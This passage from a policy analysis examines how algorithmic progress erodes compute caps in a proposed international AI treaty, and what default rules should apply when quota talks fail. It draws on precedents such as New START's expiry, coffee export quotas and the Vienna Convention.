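With a = 3, effective compute doubles in 0.63 years (ln 2 / ln 3) and grows tenfold in 2.1 years. Over a five-year cycle like the IMF's, it would grow 243-fold (3⁵). The table repeats the calculation for Tadepalli's estimates. The last column gives the level to which a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents would have to fall to offset five years of growth.

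| Estimate | Yearly gain (a) | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Drift in five years | Cap needed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low | 1.5 | 20 months | 5.5 years | 8-fold | 1.2 million |
| Tadepalli, central | 2.5 | 9 months | 2.5 years | 100-fold | 100,000 |
| Illustration | 3 | 8 months | 2.1 years | 243-fold | 41,000 |
| Tadepalli, high | 7.5 | 4 months | 1.1 years | 24,000-fold | 400 |

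A cap on the number of chips would drift further, because each new chip is also faster. If speed per chip grows 1.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute per chip grows 4.5-fold a year, doubling every five and a half months and growing about 1,800-fold in five years. A cap in FLOP per second or H100-equivalents would account for faster chips, but not for other hardware gains that these units don't measure.

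The parties would also have to allow for delays. If measuring progress takes six months and data centre owners get six months' notice of a cut, a cap that changes every year relies on data that are one year old when it takes effect and two years old when it ends. With threefold growth each year, the data would be out by a factor of nine by the end. The parties could set the cap lower from the start to make up for this.

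The formula assumes that a stays constant, but AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI. Tadepalli models this with computing hardware and the number of human researchers held fixed, much as they might be under a cap. Progress keeps accelerating by itself in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of such an acceleration, because the inputs are too uncertain. If progress did accelerate this way, each interval between updates would have to be shorter than the last.

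### Limits on research

Hardware cuts alone could not keep up with most of these rates. At threefold growth, State C's quota after five years would be about 6,000 H100-equivalents, too few for satellites to detect reliably. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner today, so hidden chips could outnumber the legal ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous AI takes less compute, finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared data centres would work for longer.

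The parties could lower the cap by less if the cap slowed research on algorithms. Barnett, who works at MIRI, doubts that it would slow this research much. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in two open model families, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers had used for each. About half would have been possible even if no researcher had more than eight H100s or could use more compute than it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2. The transformer came from experiments on a single machine with eight older chips.

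The study covers only pretraining and counts only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts. Researchers are also using more compute over time. If this trend continues, the median innovation would take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But C's quota at signing would be enough for 1,500 projects of that size.

Gundlach and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. The two findings are compatible, because Barnett asks whether researchers could have made a discovery under a cap, while Gundlach and colleagues ask how much the discovery helps at a given scale. The transformer took little compute to invent but helps most in large models, so a rule that kept every model small would have prevented most of the benefit. A national cap of 10 million H100-equivalents would still allow training runs as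 large as today's, so Barnett's result is probably the better guide for a cap that high.

The research limits in MIRI's drafts would slow algorithmic progress directly. Scher and colleagues would extend them to research that makes the agreement harder to verify, and would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. If such rules cut the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to 1.5-fold, the effective compute allowed under a fixed cap would double in about twenty months instead of eight.

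Rules limiting AI research would be hard to write. In Patel and Han's small models, most of the efficiency gain came from better data, so a ban on new model designs would miss most of it, while a broader ban might cover ordinary work such as filtering web pages. Patel and Han suspect that such filtering matters less for large models. Inspectors would also have to check whether AI systems were doing forbidden research. But without some limit on research, the parties must either keep making deep cuts in hardware or accept a cap that limits AI capabilities less each year.

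### Why shares drift more slowly

Algorithmic progress loosens the cap immediately, but it changes the balance among states only if they improve at different speeds. If A, B and C all triple their efficiency, each quota provides three times as much effective compute, and A still has four times as much as C.

The formula also works for shares if a is the ratio of two states' rates of improvement. If A improves 10% faster than C each year, the same invented figure as before, A's lead over C would take 7.3 years (ln 2 / ln 1.1) to double from 4:1 to 8:1, while the cap's effective size would double every eight months.

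Gaps between individual developers can be much larger. The American start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open model, with about 50 times less training compute. If a whole country kept such a lead, it would matter far more than a 4:1 difference in quotas. But Magic's result compares two developers at one moment, and competitors often copy good methods. Scale could also favour A, since Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers with more compute have gained more from new algorithms.

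But the parties should not adjust shares for these differences. If C received more quota because its algorithms were worse, it would have a reason to hide its best ones. Basing shares on GDP and recalculating them every five or ten years would avoid this. Technical staff could meanwhile update the cap every year or more often, much as fisheries scientists issue new catch advice each year.

### Would frequent cuts reopen the fight over shares?

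State C might object that every cut to the cap also cuts its quota, so the parties would end up arguing about shares each year anyway. If the treaty defines quotas as percentages, halving the cap takes 3 million H100-equivalents from A and 0.75 million from C but leaves their shares at 60% and 15%. Norway and Russia likewise keep their shares of Barents Sea cod when the total changes. However, the cod total goes up as well as down, whereas a compute cap that followed algorithmic progress would keep falling.

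Equal percentage cuts would also affect the states unequally. Suppose each needs 500,000 H100-equivalents for hospitals, weather forecasting and other public services. If the cap fell by two thirds a year to match threefold progress, C would have only that many left after one year, while A would still have 2 million. C would then have a good case for an exemption. Guaranteeing each state 500,000 would not work for long, because after two years the cap would be 1.1 million and the three guarantees would total 1.5 million.

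C would therefore be right about deep cuts, but small cuts would not necessarily require the parties to renegotiate their shares. More efficient algorithms would also help the hospitals, but only if the hospitals could switch to new models. The parties could also cut only the compute used to make AI more capable, as Dean and Larsen propose for companies. Inspectors would then have to check how owners used every large cluster.

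### The EU's power to update its threshold

The EU already has a legal procedure for updating a compute threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold.

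The European Commission can change the AI Act's training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations through a delegated act, without Parliament passing a new law, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Parliament and the member states have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware among the reasons for a change. The Commission still used 10²⁵ in its July 2025 guidelines for developers.

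The Act took effect in August 2024. To offset threefold yearly gains since then, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁵ FLOP to about 8 × 10²³ by December 2026. It would be about 4 × 10²⁴ on Tadepalli's low estimate of the gains and about 9 × 10²² on the high one, so even a regulator that can act within months has to choose from a fortyfold range. The Commission also has a reason to raise the threshold, because the Act singles out the most advanced models, and more models pass 10²⁵ FLOP as training runs grow.

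Scher and colleagues leave more room for error by adding a second threshold, at 10²² FLOP, below their ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between the two would need approval and monitoring. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would take 4.2 years before a run of 10²² FLOP could match what takes 10²⁴ today, so inspectors would still see runs that capable for about four years if nobody updated the thresholds. The draft's 30-day emergency power covers faster changes.

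### Dates, triggers and automatic schedules

Reviews on fixed dates are the easiest to agree on, and data centre owners can plan around them. But progress may speed up between reviews. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of capability started rising faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A review can also end without a decision, as IMF quota reviews often have.

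If measured progress triggers each update, the parties don't have to predict how fast algorithms will improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. They would use a broad set of tests and add a large safety margin, because current tests are imprecise. If the parties tolerated a doubling in efficiency, for example, they would halve the cap each time a developer matched an earlier result with half the compute, however long that took.

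Choosing what to measure is difficult. Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on shared limits based on pretraining loss, and pass each limit only once they have become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but warns that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

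A limit on loss can miss differences in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Such a limit would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz adds that companies split text into different units, which makes their losses hard to compare.

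A trigger based on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, while one based on the two capability indices would have missed the break in 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. And developers run many of the tests themselves, so a state that wanted to avoid a cut could keep its best results secret.

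Under an automatic schedule, the cap falls each year by a percentage agreed at signing, much as the EU's carbon cap falls without a new vote. Nobody can block a cut by refusing to attend a meeting or by hiding a result. But the schedule could be badly wrong. If it assumed 2.5-fold progress a year and the true rate was 7.5-fold, the cap would be nine times too loose after two years. If the true rate was 1.5-fold, the cap would be almost three times too tight, and states would have switched off chips unnecessarily.

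The best design probably combines a schedule, which keeps working when the parties disagree, with measurements that can correct it when the assumed rate is wrong. The treaty could halve the cap every year by default and let technical staff choose a different cut, between a quarter and three quarters, if several measures supported it. If effective compute would grow threefold in a year under an unchanged cap, the staff would cut the cap by two thirds to offset that growth. If they could not agree on the evidence, the default halving would still limit growth that year to 1.5-fold.

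## What should apply when talks on new quotas fail

If technical staff cannot agree on how fast algorithms are improving, a scheduled cut to the cap can take effect without their agreement. The parties also need a default rule for the whole quota table, in case they have not agreed on new shares when the old table expires. Every treaty has such a default, even if its drafters never thought about it. If the text gives only an end date, all limits end on that day.

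| Default rule | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Old quotas continue | IMF quotas |
| All limits lapse | New START in 2026, coffee export quotas in 1989 |
| A formula takes over | EU–UK fish totals, which provisionally follow the scientific advice for most stocks |
| The cap tightens by a set step | The EU carbon cap, which falls every year until lawmakers change the rate |
| An arbitrator decides | Seal hunting in the Bering Sea, 1893 |
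| Only the shares lapse and the cap stays | Atlantic yellowfin tuna, which has a total catch but no national shares |

The United States and Britain disagreed over whether Canadian ships could hunt fur seals in the open sea, and agreed that a tribunal would write joint rules if the American legal claim failed. The claim failed, and the tribunal banned hunting within 60 miles of the main breeding islands and closed a much larger area from May through July. Japan was not a party, so Japanese ships could ignore the rules, and the herd kept shrinking until all four hunting countries signed a treaty in 1911.

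MIRI's first draft treaty on AI, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, contains another default besides the 30-day limit on emergency changes. States must report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and the run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend this deadline, but the extension is not automatic.

### Why the default shapes the bargain

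The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how a fallback that nobody wants can still decide the outcome. In their model, a school board proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to an amount fixed by law. A voter whose ideal budget is $10 million, and who dislikes overspending and underspending equally, will accept anything up to:

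Highest acceptable budget = 2 × ideal budget − reversion amount

If a voter prefers spending of $10 million and minds overspending no more than underspending by the same amount, a board that wants to spend as much as possible can get $12 million when the reversion amount is $8 million, and $16 million when it is $4 million.

A strict default meant to make the world safer can instead lead to a higher cap on compute. Suppose State B has the deciding vote on the cap and thinks 8 million H100-equivalents is right, while State A drafts the proposal and wants the cap as high as possible. If the old cap of 10 million continues by default, A can do no better than leave it there. If the cap instead drops to 5 million when talks fail, B would accept up to 11 million to avoid such a deep cut, so A could raise the cap above its old level. The parties could prevent this by letting any state amend the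 proposal.

States usually bargain more directly than a school board and its voters. John Nash's bargaining solution, from 1950, picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the default. If A and C are equally skilled and can freely transfer value to each other, each gets its default value plus half of what agreement adds. Let a new agreement be worth 100 in all:

A's value = A's default + (100 − A's default − C's default) / 2

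The values in the table are invented. They measure how much the outcome is worth to each state and are not percentages of the cap.

| If talks fail | Default value to A / C | Gain from agreeing | Agreed value to A / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old quotas continue | 60 / 40 | 0 | 60 / 40 |
| All limits lapse | 30 / 20 | 50 | 55 / 45 |
| Both pay a penalty | 20 / 20 | 60 | 50 / 50 |
| Penalty, but A can leave and keep 30 | 30 / 20 | 50 | 55 / 45 |
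| A can leave and get 65, which leaves C with 15 | 65 / 15 | 20 | 75 / 25 |

If the old quotas continue, A and C already have the full 100 between them, so C has nothing to offer that would persuade A to accept a change. If the quotas lapse, A loses 30 and C loses only 20, so A needs the agreement more and has to make concessions to get it. Under the penalty, A loses 40 and C loses 20.

A harsher default does not help C unless it hurts A more than C. If each state lost 20 when talks failed, leaving them with 40 and 20, they would have a strong reason to agree, but they would again settle on 60 and 40.

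These results depend on the assumptions. If A could negotiate 70% of the gain, a lapse would give it 65, more than it had under the old quotas. Value may also be hard to transfer. C might offer A trade concessions for chips, but A's legislature could refuse to trade military or technological strength for anything. The results also assume that both sides judge the default correctly. If A thinks a lapse would be worth 60 to it and C thinks it would be worth 45 to itself, no division of 100 will satisfy both.

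The first three rows also assume that neither state can leave. In the fourth row, A can leave and keep 30, so it would never accept a penalty that left it with 20, and the bargain is the same as under a lapse. In the last row, A does so well outside the treaty that C ends up worse off than under the old quotas. A penalty therefore works only if something else keeps A in the treaty, such as access to foreign chips.

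### New START expires

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this left strategic weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026) explains that the two countries had already used the one extension the treaty allowed, so only a new deal or voluntary limits could replace it.

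In September 2025, Putin offered to respect New START's main limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sharing data, and the offer did not include verification. Trump called it a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied by the day before the treaty expired, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. In January, Trump had said, "If it expires, it expires," as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). He wanted a better agreement that included other countries.

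Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. But on the day the treaty ended, Trump turned down Putin's offer, according to Arab News' *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026). The next day China, the country Trump most wanted to add, refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage" and repeated that the two larger powers should make cuts first.

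Both countries could expand considerably. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads each could add:

| Additional deployed warheads | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

The United States could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Adding warheads to its submarines would take many months because each submarine has to return to port, and some changes to land-based missiles would take years.

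Neither country appears to have rushed to use this capacity. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament six days after the expiry that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that Congress has paid for reopening submarine missile tubes that the US Navy had closed to comply with the treaty, and has ordered plans for putting more warheads on land-based missiles. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported in February that the Navy had already begun adding missiles to some submarines.

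In August, Pentagon officials previewed a strategy review that favours more short-range nuclear weapons, but they did not say whether the deployed strategic force would grow. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) points out that the review might weaken the case for a larger strategic force, because it gives less weight to destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. The two countries no longer exchange data, so each relies largely on satellites and other intelligence to tell whether the other is still within the old limits.

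Nuclear arms control talks have hardly begun. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that US-Russian talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026), and their statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The five main nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control, according to an Arms Control Association editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

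The deadline failed to produce a deal because the Trump administration preferred having no agreement to the offer it had. A one-year extension would have kept limits on the United States and Russia while China's arsenal grew. In Nash's terms, the administration placed a high value on that outcome, and Russia had little to offer that would change its mind. A leading AI power might likewise let a compute treaty lapse if a rival outside the treaty were catching up.

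### Coffee loses its quotas

The coffee quotas were meant to keep prices up by holding surplus coffee off the market, and importing countries helped to enforce them. The quotas lapsed more than once. In 1973 rising prices caused the system to collapse, and members extended the agreement without its economic provisions, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They kept the organisation going and brought quotas back in 1980.

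Talks on new coffee quotas failed again in early March 1987. Within about a day, the New York price for May delivery fell from more than $1.20 a pound to $1.04, and analysts feared it could fall to 80 cents that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coffee prices again tumbled on world markets* (1987). Members agreed on quotas that October. Falling prices probably helped, since most exporters were losing money every month without a deal.

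The same pressure failed two years later. Brazil wanted to keep its whole share, while the United States wanted more of the mild coffee from Central America and Colombia. Importers also resented exporters who sold surplus coffee cheaply to countries outside the agreement. The members could not agree on how to distribute quotas and suspended them at the start of July 1989. By 4 July, the newsletter article *International Coffee Organization Export Quota System Collapses; Prices Plummet* (Neagle, 1989) was already reporting the fall in prices.

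Exporters released coffee they had been holding back, and much of the world's stock moved from producing countries to importing ones. *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (Foli, 1995) reports that the average price more than halved between 1988 and 1992, when it reached its lowest level in twenty years. Later coffee agreements contained no export quotas. In the 1990s a group of exporters tried to limit sales without the importers' help, but they gave up early in the next decade.

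Importers had less reason than exporters to end the deadlock, because they got cheaper coffee while it lasted. The quota system had depended on importers to enforce it, so exporters could not restore it alone. Countries that export chips would have a similar enforcement role in a compute treaty. If quotas lapsed, their companies could sell to buyers who had wanted more than the old limits allowed, and their governments might not hurry to restore those limits.

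### What treaty law requires

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) covers cases that a treaty's own text does not. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Finke quotes the three articles that matter most here.

Article 54 allows a treaty to end, or a party to withdraw, as the treaty's text provides or at any time with the consent of all parties. An end date therefore takes effect without a vote. If the treaty had no end date, A could keep its 60% share by refusing to consent to the treaty's end.

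Article 56 covers treaties with no clause on ending or withdrawal. A party may leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. C could not safely assume that it had this right, so the drafters should state whether it does.

A state might also argue that the world has changed too much for the treaty to bind it. Article 62 allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. Courts apply these conditions strictly. In 1973 the International Court of Justice rejected Iceland's argument that changes in fishing had released it from an agreement with Britain, and in 1997 it rejected a similar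 argument from Hungary about dams on the Danube.

Better algorithms and uneven economic growth would probably not qualify, because drafters who include revision clauses plainly foresee such changes. Finke thinks the most likely case is a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. Even that would be hard to call unforeseen if the drafters had written a withdrawal clause with outsiders in mind.

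In practice, the law mostly affects how legitimate a departure looks. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from having nuclear weapons. Many members do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea built the weapons anyway.

Unless a treaty provides otherwise, its expiry releases the parties from all remaining obligations under it, including inspections and reports. Drafters can avoid this by giving only the quota table an end date. The parties to the 1968 coffee agreement did something similar when they deleted the quotas but kept the organisation.

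### Comparing the defaults for compute

| Default rule | Who gains from delay | What a failure would let loose |
|---|---|---|
| Old quotas continue | State A | Nothing at once, but better algorithms loosen an unchanged cap |
| All limits lapse | Whoever can build fastest, probably A | New chips within months |
| A formula takes over | State C, if its economy is growing fastest | Nothing |
| The cap tightens | Any state that wants a lower cap | Nothing, unless a state leaves |
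| An arbitrator decides | Neither side clearly | Nothing, unless the loser rejects the ruling |
| Only the shares lapse | Whoever can install chips fastest | A race for any room under the cap |

Continuing the old quotas is the easiest default to agree on, and it keeps the limits in force. But A can keep its share by doing nothing, as the largest IMF members have done. C's only leverage is the threat to leave, which will be stronger if C builds its own chip industry. The parties could improve this default by freezing only the shares and letting technical staff continue to lower the cap.

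A formula helps C because A can no longer gain by stalling. It also leaves little to bargain over. If the formula would give A a value of 52 and C a value of 48, those values already add up to the full 100, and A could do better only by offering C something in return. The main negotiation would therefore take place at signing, when A would ask for a formula that shifts quotas slowly or guarantees it a minimum. A could accept such a formula more easily than an immediate cut, since it could not be sure how fast C would grow.

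A tightening cap is the only default in the table that makes failure safer, at least while everyone stays in. Whether a state would sign it depends on the size of the cut. A can calculate in advance that the harsh penalty in the earlier example would move it from 60 to 50. Suppose instead that every quota shrinks by 5% for each year without agreement on new ones, and that its value falls in proportion. After one year, the default is worth 57 to A and 38 to C, so they would agree on 59.5 and 40.5. After ten years, it is worth about 36 and 24, so they would agree on about 56 and 44. A would risk little by signing, but C would have to wait years for much of a gain.

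States might also let a penalty take effect instead of reaching a deal. In 2011 the US Congress gave a committee of both parties a few months to find $1.2 trillion in savings, with automatic cuts to military and domestic spending if it failed. The cuts were meant to be so unpopular with both parties that they would never take effect. The committee failed anyway, the cuts began in March 2013, and Congress softened them later that year. A compute penalty could likewise fail to produce a deal and later be softened. State A could also avoid the penalty by leaving the treaty, an option Congress did not have.

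Arbitration could reduce extreme claims. In American baseball, arbitrators in salary disputes must choose either the player's figure or the club's, so both sides have reason to be moderate. If A demanded 60% of the cap and C proposed 50% for A, an arbitrator who thought 52.2% was right would pick C's figure, the closer of the two. But arbitration would let outsiders decide a question of the great powers' own security. MIRI's later draft gave the United States and China vetoes because neither seemed likely to accept that. They might accept arbitration on smaller matters, such as the conversion rate for a new chip.

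If the states' shares lapsed but the cap on the total stayed in force, the total would still be formally limited. With the cap full, nobody could add chips until old ones were retired. Suppose C retired 300,000 H100-equivalents and A's companies used the freed capacity before C could replace them. C's share would fall from 15% to 12% without any negotiation. C might then ignore the cap, and inspectors could not easily hold any one state responsible for the excess. The yellowfin tuna fishery has the same problem.

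### The case for letting limits lapse

The best argument for a lapse is that A may never negotiate seriously without one, since it could keep even an outdated share by refusing to meet. Deadlines sometimes work. The United States and Russia extended New START in 2021 days before it expired, after years with few constructive talks. Coffee members restored their quotas seven months after talks failed in March 1987. An end date also limits how long a bad deal can bind the parties.

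How dangerous a lapse would be depends on what the treaty limits. If it limited only hardware, states would first have to obtain chips and house them. The record for building a frontier data centre is about four months, and Finke says the fastest planned time for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. If installed compute then grew at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, the three states would go from 10 million H100-equivalents to 26 million in the first year, or more if they had prepared before the deadline.

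If the treaty also limited training runs, a state could exceed that limit without building anything. The loosest training limit in any of the AI proposals is 10²⁷ FLOP. On MIRI's assumptions about efficiency, a tenth of State A's existing chips could finish a run of that size in under three weeks, which is hardly enough time for talks to resume.

A lapse in compute quotas would be harder to reverse than a lapse in limits on warheads or coffee exports. Under a new treaty, the United States and Russia could take extra warheads off their missiles, and coffee exporters could have gone back to storing beans. States could also switch off extra chips, but they could not undo what those chips had already produced. Once a state has trained a dangerous model, it can run it on far fewer chips than it used for training, and thieves can copy it. A new agreement that came seven months late, as the coffee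 agreement did in 1987, might come too late to prevent the harm. Supporters of a lapse could point out that New START's expiry has not yet set off a rapid build-up, but much of any build-up would be slow, and both governments have an interest in watching what the other does first.

A deadline can put pressure on the parties even if the limits do not end with it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to meet after 25 years and decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Letting it lapse was not one of the choices. At the 1995 conference, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to an indefinite extension, and in return the nuclear powers accepted a programme that included finishing a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. The test ban opened for signature on time but has never entered into force, and the countries without nuclear weapons can no longer use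 an extension deadline as leverage.
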